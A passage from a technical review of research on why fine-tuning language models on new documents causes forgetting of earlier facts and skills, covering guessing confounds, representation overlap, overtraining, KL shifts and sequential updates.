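|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Basic arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.46 | 0.48 |
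| Average of all thirteen tasks | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The paper describes CommonsenseQA as the only benchmark on which any model lost more than two points, but its results also show this four-point loss in arithmetic.

A model also can't lose much on a test it was already failing. Gemma-3-1B scored 0.26 on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 0.25. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that a model really knew, and therefore could forget, as

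(k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1)

where k is the number of options. For Gemma, this is (4 × 0.26 − 1) / 3, or about 1.3% of the questions. Its unchanged MMLU score is almost no evidence that training preserved general knowledge.

Gains can be misleading too. At the highest learning rate, Gemma's average score rose from 0.46 to 0.52, and Öncel and colleagues conclude that general abilities tolerate a much higher rate than factual knowledge does. But three tasks account for the whole rise, and arithmetic fell from 0.55 to 0.47. One of the three is BoolQ, where the score was 0.38 at every lower rate and 0.62 at the highest. Those two scores add up to one, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

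Averages can also hide losses within a single test. On 13,442 true/false questions about older events, 26.0% of OLMo2-7B's answers changed from wrong to right and 9.3% changed from right to wrong, a net gain of 16.7 points. The model gained about 3,495 right answers and lost about 1,250. Its accuracy would have improved by the same amount if it had gained about 2,245 right answers and lost none.

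A separate table in the paper indicates that the model answered 62% of questions correctly before training. If so, it lost about 15% of the answers it originally had right. But the same table gives its accuracy after training as 69%, a rise of 7 points instead of 16.7. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Not every lost answer is a forgotten fact. Suppose two models know nothing and answer true/false questions at random. On average, the second will get 25% of the questions wrong that the first got right. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many answers guessing would turn from right to wrong in a model that does know some of them:

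expected share = (1 − a₀)(1 − a₁) / (k − 1)

Here a₀ and a₁ are the accuracies before and after training. The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and that its guesses before and after training are unrelated. With accuracies of 62% and 69%, the expected share is 0.38 × 0.31, or 11.8%, which is more than the 9.3% observed, so guessing alone could account for every lost answer. If accuracy really rose by 16.7 points, the expected share is 8.1%, and the remaining 1.2% of questions may reflect forgetting.

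This correction probably removes too much, because the updated model is a modified copy of the original and will often repeat the same guess. Results for Llama-3.2-1B support this, since only 10.2% of its answers to these questions turned from right to wrong, while the formula predicts about 16%. For OLMo2-7B, real forgetting could affect anywhere from almost none of the questions to 9.3% of them. Asking each question several times in different wordings would narrow the range, since learned facts should produce more consistent answers than guessing.

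Guessing also complicates another result. Across 191 combinations of models, learning rates, datasets and LoRA ranks, Öncel and colleagues found that models which gained more right answers also lost more:

share lost ≈ 0.60 × share gained + 2.5 points

A model that gained right answers on 20% of the questions would be expected to lose right answers on about 14.5%. The researchers suggest that facts share the same weights, so storing new ones disturbs old ones. That may be true, but a model that changes more will also change more of its guesses, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The slope of 0.60 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many old facts a model loses for each new one it learns.

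### Does longer pretraining make a model more fragile?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after instruction tuning. They instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

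To find the cause, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, the models with noise still improved with longer pretraining because the base model's gains outweighed the extra damage. Later those gains shrank, and the models with noise got worse as pretraining continued. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

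Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a fuller version of the rule that damage grows with roughly the square of a small change to the parameters:

rise in the original loss ≈ ½ × (distance the parameters move)² × curvature

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in a given direction. If the curvature doubles, the same update in that direction raises the loss by twice as much.

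The number of training tokens may matter less than how pretraining ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and Rofin and colleagues argue that this makes models more sensitive. In two models whose rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, sensitivity to noise was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. But Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found greater sensitivity after longer training, so the number of tokens seems to matter too.

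Changing how a model is pretrained can also reduce later forgetting, without shortening pretraining. Watts and colleagues took a version of OLMo-2-1B that had trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, using an optimiser that favours parameter values where small changes do little damage. After later fine-tuning on mathematics, the model lost 31% less of its earlier benchmark performance than one that had the same amount of pretraining but went through the usual final stage.

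Very small models can also lose abilities because they have little spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish. To protect the models' English, they added a penalty for changing earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had less capacity to spare, and even with the penalty it could improve in Spanish only by losing some English.

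The web-text study's results partly fit this pattern. Llama-3.2-1B had by far the most original training per parameter and was the only model that got worse on newer events, while OLMo2-7B had the least and gained the most. Across the six models, the rank correlation between tokens per parameter and overall gain was −0.63, but with so few models, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.16). Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, since it gained little despite having relatively few tokens per parameter. The models also differ in size, design and training data. The gains were measured on news questions, so the correlation is not direct evidence that heavily pretrained models lose more unrelated ability.

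The evidence for that is also limited. Springer and colleagues did not see catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for their 1-billion-parameter model, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show it. Their experiments with full-sized models used instruction tuning and training on images, not new documents. A more direct test would be to train versions of one model, saved at different points in pretraining, on the same document until they had learned it equally well, then compare how much their scores on unrelated benchmarks fell.

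## Why does a full update disturb things the document never mentions?

Every prompt passes through the same weight matrices, so a change made for one document can alter the model's response to any other text. A gradient step on a token with input vector h and error signal d shifts a weight matrix's output for another input vector q by −η (h · q) d, where η is the learning rate. The shift depends on q only through the dot product h · q, which measures how much the two internal representations overlap.

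Kaplan and colleagues apply this to stored facts. Suppose the model learns a new fact whose subject has the key k and whose answer has the direction u. For an old subject with the key k′, the score of the new answer changes by

change in score = η [u · (u − ū)] (k · k′)

where ū is still the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The part in square brackets sets how hard training pushes the new answer, and it is the same for every old subject. Only the overlap, k · k′, differs from one old subject to another.

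Suppose the model learns that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, and this raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 3 logits (scores before the model converts them to probabilities). Before this update, "Italy" is 2 logits ahead of "Greece" for Milan.

| Overlap between the new subject and Milan | Rise in "Greece" for Milan | Italy's lead afterwards | Probability of "Italy" if only these two compete |
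|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 66% |
| 0.71 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 47% |

The same write overturns the stored answer at an overlap of 0.71 but not at 0.45. Both overlaps are averages that Kaplan and colleagues measured for invented names, but the 3 and the 2 are made up. Training on a real document makes many such writes, and their effects can add up or cancel out.

The same reasoning applies to all the parameters at once. To a first approximation, a small step on new text changes the loss on an old question by −η times the dot product of their gradients. For one matrix and one token from each text, this dot product is (d · d′)(h · h′), the overlap of the errors times the overlap of the inputs. A full update adds up these products over every matrix in the model.

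Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested whether this sum predicts forgetting. They trained five Qwen and Llama models on benchmark questions the models had answered incorrectly, then retested the models on questions they had answered correctly. They split the previously correct questions with a negative dot product into thirds. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the most negative third and 0.9% of the least negative third. The gap was similarly clear in most of the 20 comparisons, though it almost disappeared for one Llama model on medical questions (12.6% against 11.1%).

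Between 47% and 76% of the parameters contributed to forgetting. Chance alone would give about 50%, and all the Qwen results were fairly close to that. So forgetting doesn't seem to come from a small group of harmful parameters. In most cases, the harmful contributions were larger in total than the helpful ones.

### Learning unknown facts costs known ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured this harm in PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts across ten different prompts. They then trained the model on question-answer pairs containing various mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

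The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell along a nearly straight line:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × known share + (−8.3) × unknown share

Each share is the number of examples of that kind that the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set. The line explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the model had known best was still 95.6% at the best stopping point, but fell to 55.8% once the model had learned the whole set.

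The model also got worse at recalling kinds of fact that were absent from the training set. For example, learning where obscure places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. On questions about these absent kinds of fact, the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 instead of −8.3.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and their 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They held out another set of facts that the model knew well. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high throughout. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, followed the same pattern and ended 11 to 12 points lower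 than with training on known facts alone.

Training only some parts of the small model changed both results together:

| Parts trained | Unknown facts learned | Held-back known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward output matrices | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward input matrices | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward matrices | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |
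| Everything, on known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers did as much harm as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers did little harm but taught the model almost nothing new. In the two larger models, however, training all the attention matrices did cause forgetting, and the models avoided it only when a single type of attention matrix was trained. Forgetting seems to depend more on how much new knowledge a model takes in than on which part of the model takes it in.

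### Names that resemble real places

These experiments show that learning new facts causes the loss, but they don't show that overlap causes it. To test overlap directly, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country. They made some names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for the others. The questions, countries and training settings were the same for both kinds of name.

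The model learned every new fact, whether the facts were about places with name-like names or places labeled with random identifiers. A million facts about name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. Facts about random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented or random ones made little difference. Name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and identifiers by about 4.

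They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before any training, they measured the cosine similarity between the original model's vectors for the new names and for real cities. (Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one.) They trained a separate model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

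| New names | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple classifier trained to recognise cities put the four kinds in the same order. Since the researchers chose the names and measured similarity beforehand, this is good evidence that resemblance to known subjects causes forgetting. It is slightly weaker evidence that the dot product itself is the cause, because names built from different pieces differ in other ways too. Random strings are rare in ordinary text, so a document about real people will probably behave more like the name-like condition.

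Kaplan and colleagues also measured how far the model's vectors for known places drifted at layer 14 of 28, defining drift as one minus the cosine similarity between a place's vector before and after training. Drift reached about 5% in the first epoch with both kinds of name, while the model was learning the task. It then stayed there with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places. The known places also moved relative to one another. Self-distillation, which holds the model close to its earlier output probabilities, kept drift near 5% even with name-like places.

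### A formula for forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues combine these influences in one expression:

chance of forgetting a fact ≈ g(m / (η √(S / D)))

Here m is the old fact's margin, the lead its right answer had before training. D is the number of entries in each vector, and g is a function that falls as its input grows. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. Quadrupling the number of new facts while keeping that average the same would therefore disturb the old fact twice as much, the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

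The formula rests on several assumptions:

- One matrix stands for the whole network's store of facts, and training adds small, separate changes to it.
- The keys stay the same throughout training.
- The answer directions are spread evenly, as if chosen at random.
- The new facts all have different answers, none of which is the answer to the old fact.
- The combined effect of many small disturbances follows a bell curve.

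Some of these assumptions don't hold in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some countries appear more than once among the answers, and the drift they measured at layer 14 means the keys moved. They therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting they cause.

Some evidence suggests that the margin matters. Accuracy on facts that the small Qwen model had answered correctly under only some prompts fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than for facts it had always answered correctly.

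The role of S is harder to reconcile with the measurements. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 202,500. Ten thousand name-like places cannot give more than 10,000, because a cosine similarity is never above 1. The formula would therefore predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. Raw similarity may be the wrong measure because it includes whatever all the model's vectors have in common, so an identifier can score 0.45 without being closely related to Milan in particular.

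### What all the new facts have in common

The part that all keys share can do damage of its own. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, write each key as a shared direction plus a direction specific to that fact. The specific directions are nearly at right angles, so the overlap between any two keys is roughly a constant, α. During training, the internal vector for every old fact then moves at the same rate:

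rate of movement ≈ −α × average error signal of the new facts

The errors from new facts mostly cancel when the facts need very different answers, because they point in different directions, but they add up and push every old fact the same way when the new facts all need the same kind of answer. This could explain why a million identifiers did so little harm, since their answers were spread evenly across countries and the shared part of the push would largely cancel.

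Palit and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people whose answers didn't overlap, then on new people whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, while recall of the second group hardly changed. Subtracting the average change in scores across the first group's facts removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. When the new people's answers came from both sets, the model forgot both groups gradually.

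They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, trained on documents about new people or products. Removing the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size restored none. The evidence comes from only one ordinary language model, but it shows that much of the forgetting in that model came from a weight change common to the new facts.

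A single document is likely to produce this kind of push, because its sentences share a subject and a style. This may partly explain why training on one document did far more damage than training on broad web text, though neither study measured the shared push.

### Popular answers

How exposed an old fact is depends on its answer as well as on the overlap between subjects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 people, places and other entities. They called a fact popular if many other facts in the network had the same answer. They then taught models false replacements, for example that the capital of France is Lyon, and retested them on facts up to five links away that the models had previously answered correctly.

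In all four models, which had 2 to 31 billion parameters, popular facts were more likely than rare ones to become wrong. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors than changing a rare one, most clearly in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers used LoRA, so they did not test full updates.

In their results, how similarly two names were spelled barely predicted whether the old fact became wrong, with a correlation of only 0.05 across about 139,000 pairs. Pairs with very similar names had an error rate of 63.5%, compared with about 35% for dissimilar pairs, but they made up less than 1% of the total. However, spelling is a poor measure of how similarly a model represents two names. Paris and Lyon share few letters, but a model may represent them in much the same way. Comparing the model's vectors for the same pairs would be a fairer test of overlap.

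The forgetting formula also does not easily explain the effect of popularity. Popular facts might be expected to have large margins, which should protect them. Their overlap with other facts may outweigh that protection, or a popular answer may not mean that the model knows the particular fact well. Zhang and colleagues found that changing popular facts disturbed attention to neighbouring entities more, which is consistent with popular facts sharing more of the model's internal mechanisms with other facts. They did not test whether that disturbance caused the errors.

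The word "spread" may also be misleading, because it suggests that errors pass from fact to fact. When the 9-billion-parameter model learned false facts without any protection, 93.9% of the correct facts one link away became wrong, and so did 74.6% of those five links away. If errors passed from fact to fact, they should fade more with distance. Such a small decline looks more like broad damage, although the researchers also tested 50 unrelated questions to check for a general collapse.

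### Limited capacity or a habit of answering?

A lack of capacity doesn't explain why the two kinds of name in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment caused different amounts of forgetting. A model that has run out of room would have to overwrite old facts to store new ones, but this model learned a million identifier facts while forgetting little, and those facts needed as much room as the name-like ones. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than eight bits, so a million such choices take about a megabyte, while the model's weights take up about three gigabytes at 16 bits each. Capacity can still matter in very small or very heavily trained models, as Marek and colleagues found.

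Another possible explanation is that the model learns to give confident answers without drawing on facts it learned earlier. It may learn this when training rewards it for naming a country that it can't work out from those facts. Gekhman and colleagues' model became less accurate on kinds of fact they had left out of training, which fits this explanation.

They also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. With the replacements, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8% at both points, but the share of questions it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. Its accuracy on all the questions therefore fell from about 36.3% to 34.4%, roughly half the loss with the original answers.

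This experiment can't distinguish a habit of guessing from overlap, because replacing the answers removes both the reward for guessing and the new facts that could interfere with old ones. Random identifiers are a better test, because training on them rewards guessing just as much as training on name-like places does. They caused only a small loss, which is evidence against a general habit of answering. The model may still learn a narrower habit of guessing about anything that resembles the training questions. These experiments could hardly distinguish that habit from overlap, because both would spread by resemblance.

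### Does the shift in output probabilities explain forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single measurement that predicts forgetting. They compared training on supplied answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own answers and training favours the successful ones. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same accuracy on the new task. The best predictor was how far the model's output probabilities moved on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

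KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / p(y))

The sum is over possible outputs y, where p₀ is the probability the original model gives y and p is the probability the updated model gives it. The sum is zero if the two models give every output the same probability. The researchers average it over prompts from the new task, so they don't need any of the model's original training data.

Most of the comparisons used a small image network that had learned to classify both digits and clothing. The network was then trained further to tell odd digits from even ones, and tested to see what it had forgotten about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could do the task in many equally accurate ways.

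| Measurement | Share of variation in forgetting it explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, as defined above | 96% |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 93% |
| Size of the weight changes, three measures | 34% to 58% |
| Size of the changes in internal vectors, two measures | 52% to 55% |

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so choosing a smaller shift reduced forgetting in this network. In language models trained on mathematics, science and tool use, the size of the shift, measured by KL divergence, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

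Other studies found a looser link. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation across models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports mixed results. Among models trained on invented news, larger shifts went with greater losses in mathematics and instruction following, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.54. When the training documents were biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative, so larger shifts mostly went with smaller losses.

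The results with random identifiers suggest why the measure may work less well for new facts. The model started with no information about either kind of place and ended up answering every question about both correctly, so its probabilities on the new facts must have changed a lot in both cases. Yet only the name-like places caused much forgetting. The measure covers only the new text, so it can't show which old inputs undergo the same shift. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is still unknown why larger shifts disturb old knowledge, and overlap is one possible reason.

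The rank of the update explains less. Even a rank-one update can disturb every input that resembles the one it was made for. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, every training method produced full-rank weight changes, so rank could not account for the differences in forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues also trained with LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, and the model learned about 95% of the unknown facts at both. Accuracy on held-back known facts was 81.4% at rank 16 and 83.4% at rank 64, compared with 78.0% after a full update. Low rank helped a little, but rank 16 did worse than rank 64. Rakotonirina and colleagues attributed stronger protection to low rank, though they were measuring general abilities.

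### What is different about updating everything?

Overlap applies to any update, including one limited to a few layers. A full update also changes the inputs to later layers and moves the parameters further.

Take two matrices in a row and leave out the non-linear function between them. If training adds Δ₁ to the first and Δ₂ to the second, the output for an input h becomes

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) h = W₂W₁h + W₂Δ₁h + Δ₂W₁h + Δ₂Δ₁h

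The second term is the old upper matrix applied to an altered input. The last term appears only when both matrices change. In the small Llama model, updating only the middle-upper layers leaves layers 0 to 9 unchanged, so the vectors entering layer 10 are the same as before for every prompt. A full update can change the vectors from the first layer onwards, and each later layer then has to work with altered inputs that may not suit its weights.

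This follows from the arithmetic, but we have to infer how much accuracy is lost as a result. The closest evidence is Ahuja and Blevins's test on Gemma, where restoring the lowest layers' original weights recovered 2.2 points of reading comprehension. A more direct test would restore layers 0 to 9 of the Llama model after a full update and measure how much specificity returned.

The distance comes from Adam. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, after Adam's usual correction, these averages are just the gradient g and its square, so the parameter moves by

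η × g / √(g²) = ±η

Parameters that have almost nothing to do with the new text can therefore move as far as those that matter most to it.

If N parameters each move by η, the length of the whole step is η√N. Llama-3.2-1B has 1.24 billion parameters, about 61 million of them in each layer. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the lengths are:

- **Full update:** 0.00001 × √1,240,000,000 ≈ 0.35
- **Three layers:** 0.00001 × √183,000,000 ≈ 0.14

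The full step is about 2.6 times as long. Excluding the table of token vectors, the ratio is 2.3. Many entries in that table may have gradients too small for Adam to scale up fully. Later steps are usually shorter because gradients that change sign partly cancel in Adam's running average.

If damage grows with the square of the distance and all directions are equally sensitive, a step 2.6 times as long does 6.8 times the damage. In Liu and colleagues' main results on RippleEdit, the full update lowered specificity 8.4 times as much as the middle-upper-layer update did. The two ratios are close, but that may be a coincidence because the other scoring method gave a different result.

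The size of the weight change alone is also a poor predictor of forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image network, large changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. A larger change allows more interference, but the damage still depends on which old inputs the change affects.

### From lost facts to lost skills

Almost all the evidence for overlap comes from questions about facts. None of these experiments tests whether overlap also explains the loss of general abilities, for example whether a model gets worse at mathematics because new facts have overwritten the knowledge it needs. Some results suggest that facts and skills can be lost separately.

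Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary instructions with responses. Its accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from the peak. Its responses improved over the same training, and a judging model rated them above reference answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before training.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found something close to the reverse. They ran ordinary continued pretraining, with full updates, on 5,000 invented news articles. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, along with the base model from which its developers made it:

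| Test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After training on the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the news | not reported | 15.5% | 40.9% |
| Hard mathematics | 27.4% | 49.9% | 24.5% |
| Following exact instructions | 57.2% | 80.7% | 65.8% |
| Writing short programs | 56.1% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1% | 42.9% | 38.3% |
| Mixed reasoning (Big-Bench Hard) | 49.5% | 53.7% | 52.3% |

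The largest losses were in the skills that instruction tuning and later training had improved most. Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 for this model, 0.94 and 0.98 for two others, and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that training on plain documents pushes a model back towards its base version.

Qwen3-8B's later training had made it worse on some tests, so reversion toward the base model should raise its scores on them. On Big-Bench Hard, the base model scored 56.5% and the finished model 47.4%, and training on the news raised the score to 53.9%. On MMLU-Pro, the base model also did better than the finished model, at 47.4% against 34.7%, but training on the news lowered the score further, to 26.9%. In the table above, mathematics also ended slightly below the base model's score. Reversion explains much of the pattern,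 but some of the damage must have another cause.

Overlap may still be involved, though it may have little to do with facts. News articles and mathematics problems both use the parts of the model that determine what kind of text comes next. Training on articles could therefore weaken the model's tendency to work through a problem step by step, without removing any mathematical knowledge. Small disturbances also build up over a long solution. If a solution has 20 steps, lowering the accuracy of each step from 99% to 97% lowers the chance that the whole solution is right from about 82% to about 54%. The same change would barely affect scores on a test with one-word answers.

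A version of the identifier experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could write two sets of documents in the same style, one about people and places with realistic names and the other about random identifiers, and train a model on each until it had learned them equally well. The identifier documents should harm mathematics much less than the other set if the model loses skills because it loses facts, but about as much if plain documents weaken the habits that instruction tuning taught.

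## Do earlier facts survive later updates, and are lost ones erased?

Keeping a model up to date means training it on one document after another, and each update after the first starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. Most of the experiments so far began each trial with the original model, so they don't test whether training on the tenth document makes the model lose what it learned from the first.

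### Twenty facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, twenty invented facts one at a time. They merged each update, or "write", into the weights before starting the next. They designed the facts to contradict the model's existing knowledge, and before training it answered only 4% of the test questions correctly.

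They compared two kinds of training data: repeated statements, which presented the same fact many times in two formats, and varied examples, which restated it in 24 ways. The main experiment used LoRA and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with responses. Repeated statements are the closer match to continued pretraining on a single document, which also repeats one wording many times.

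Some test questions only required the model to state the fact. Others required it to apply the fact, combine it with other knowledge or reason about a counterfactual. On these harder questions, O'Neill and colleagues compared a lenient score, for stating the new fact, with a strict score, for using it correctly.

| | Repeated statements | Varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between stating a fact and using it, after one write | 26 to 28 points | 3 to 4 points |
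| Correct answers about earlier facts, after twenty writes | 1% | 46% |
| The same test with a second set of invented facts | 2.9% | 36.8% |

Training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not help the model use the fact, which fits the earlier evidence that one wording ties a fact to one kind of prompt. The difference in retention is new, and it also appeared with other training methods. Across 15 combinations of data, method and type of update, including full updates, the models with the largest gap after one write tended to retain the least after twenty writes (a rank correlation of −0.68).

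To test whether a fact learned from varied examples is harder to dislodge, O'Neill and colleagues crossed the two kinds of data, so that a fact written one way could be followed by facts written the other way. Retention depended mainly on how they wrote the later facts. When the later facts used varied examples, the format of the original fact made no clear difference, with an interval from −11.5 to 14.1 points. This allows for a modest effect, but not one as large as the difference between 1% and 46%. Rewriting the first document in many ways therefore gives little protection if the next one is a single sentence repeated 24 times.

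The size of the updates could explain part of this. Twenty-four steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, probably because updates from the same sentence point in similar directions, while those from different examples partly cancel out. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference, and say varied examples may preserve earlier facts partly by changing the weights less. A fairer test would scale down the repeated-sentence updates so that both kinds of training change the weights by the same amount, then compare how well earlier facts are retained.

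Repeated updates damaged other abilities even when the training examples were varied. After twenty updates, the average score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% on 100 unrelated questions covering school mathematics, general knowledge and following a required format. Accuracy at using a new fact placed in the prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that LoRA left general abilities intact after training on one document, but these declines suggest that the protection may not last through twenty updates. Some of the apparent forgetting of facts could therefore come from broader damage to the model's ability to answer.

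Other sequences of updates show similar losses. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model recalled 61.2% of 3,000 facts after training on them all at once, but only about a fifth as many when they were written in sequence without returning to earlier ones. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) fed five models real findings from cancer trials in 48 weekly batches, and also found it difficult to preserve earlier updates while adding new ones.

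### Does a wrong answer mean the fact is gone?

When a model stops answering a question correctly after further training, the training may have erased the fact, or the fact may still be in the weights but no longer be retrieved by that question. The two failures look the same to someone asking the question. The difference matters for repairing the model, because a fact that is still in the weights might be recovered without the original document. It also matters for removing private or dangerous information, because a model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it.

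O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of lost facts in the log probability of a standard sentence stating each one. They calculated how much of the original gain remained:

share retained = (log p now − log p before the write) / (log p just after the write − log p before the write)

In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. The median share retained in these cases was 69%. Of the models' 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained something from a fact written later. A model asked about the third fact might therefore answer with the nineteenth, even though the sentence stating the third remained far more probable than it was originally.

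This suggests a problem of access, but the measure covers the whole sentence, and most of a sentence is not the answer. Here is an invented example of how the log probability could divide:

| | Words other than the answer | Answer | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | −28 | −12 | −40 |
| Just after the write | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| After the later writes | −3 | −12 | −15 |

The sentence has kept 25 of the 36 points it gained, or 69%, but the answer is no more probable than before the model learned the fact. The model still gives the subject and the phrasing a higher probability, but it has lost the link between them and the answer. Real sentences may not divide this way, but we can't rule that out from the total. Even if the answer stayed probable, the model might produce it only after the wording used in training.

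After twenty varied writes, O'Neill and colleagues also put the written facts back into the prompt, and the models answered 77.4% of the questions that required applying or combining them. This shows that the models could still use a fact given in the prompt, but not that the fact remained in the weights. The test also used models trained on varied examples, which had completely lost only three facts. Models trained on repeated statements, which accounted for nearly all the complete losses, may have suffered more general damage.

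### Abilities and facts that come back

Changing the prompt can sometimes recover an ability that a model seems to have lost. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that a model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks it was just trained on. In their experiments, old behaviour returned when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data. If so, twenty writes in the same format could lead a model to treat any question about an invented fact as a request for a recently written fact.

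A prompt that restores a lost answer may have supplied that answer, so the test needs a control. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) reports a model that failed all 408 requests from an old task after training on a new one. When the prompt included the identifier of the right procedure, which contained none of the steps, the same model completed 69.85% of the requests. The original Qwen3-8B model, which had not trained on the task, usually chose the right procedure when given its identifier but completed no requests. The ability to carry out the procedure must therefore have come from the earlier training and survived the later training. Such a test is harder to design for a fact, because a hint specific enough to help may contain the answer.

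Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided the problem by retraining on other facts. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and then on questions about the same people until it answered nearly all of them.
2. They trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.
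3. They took copies of the model from different points in this training and retrained each one on questions about half of the original people.
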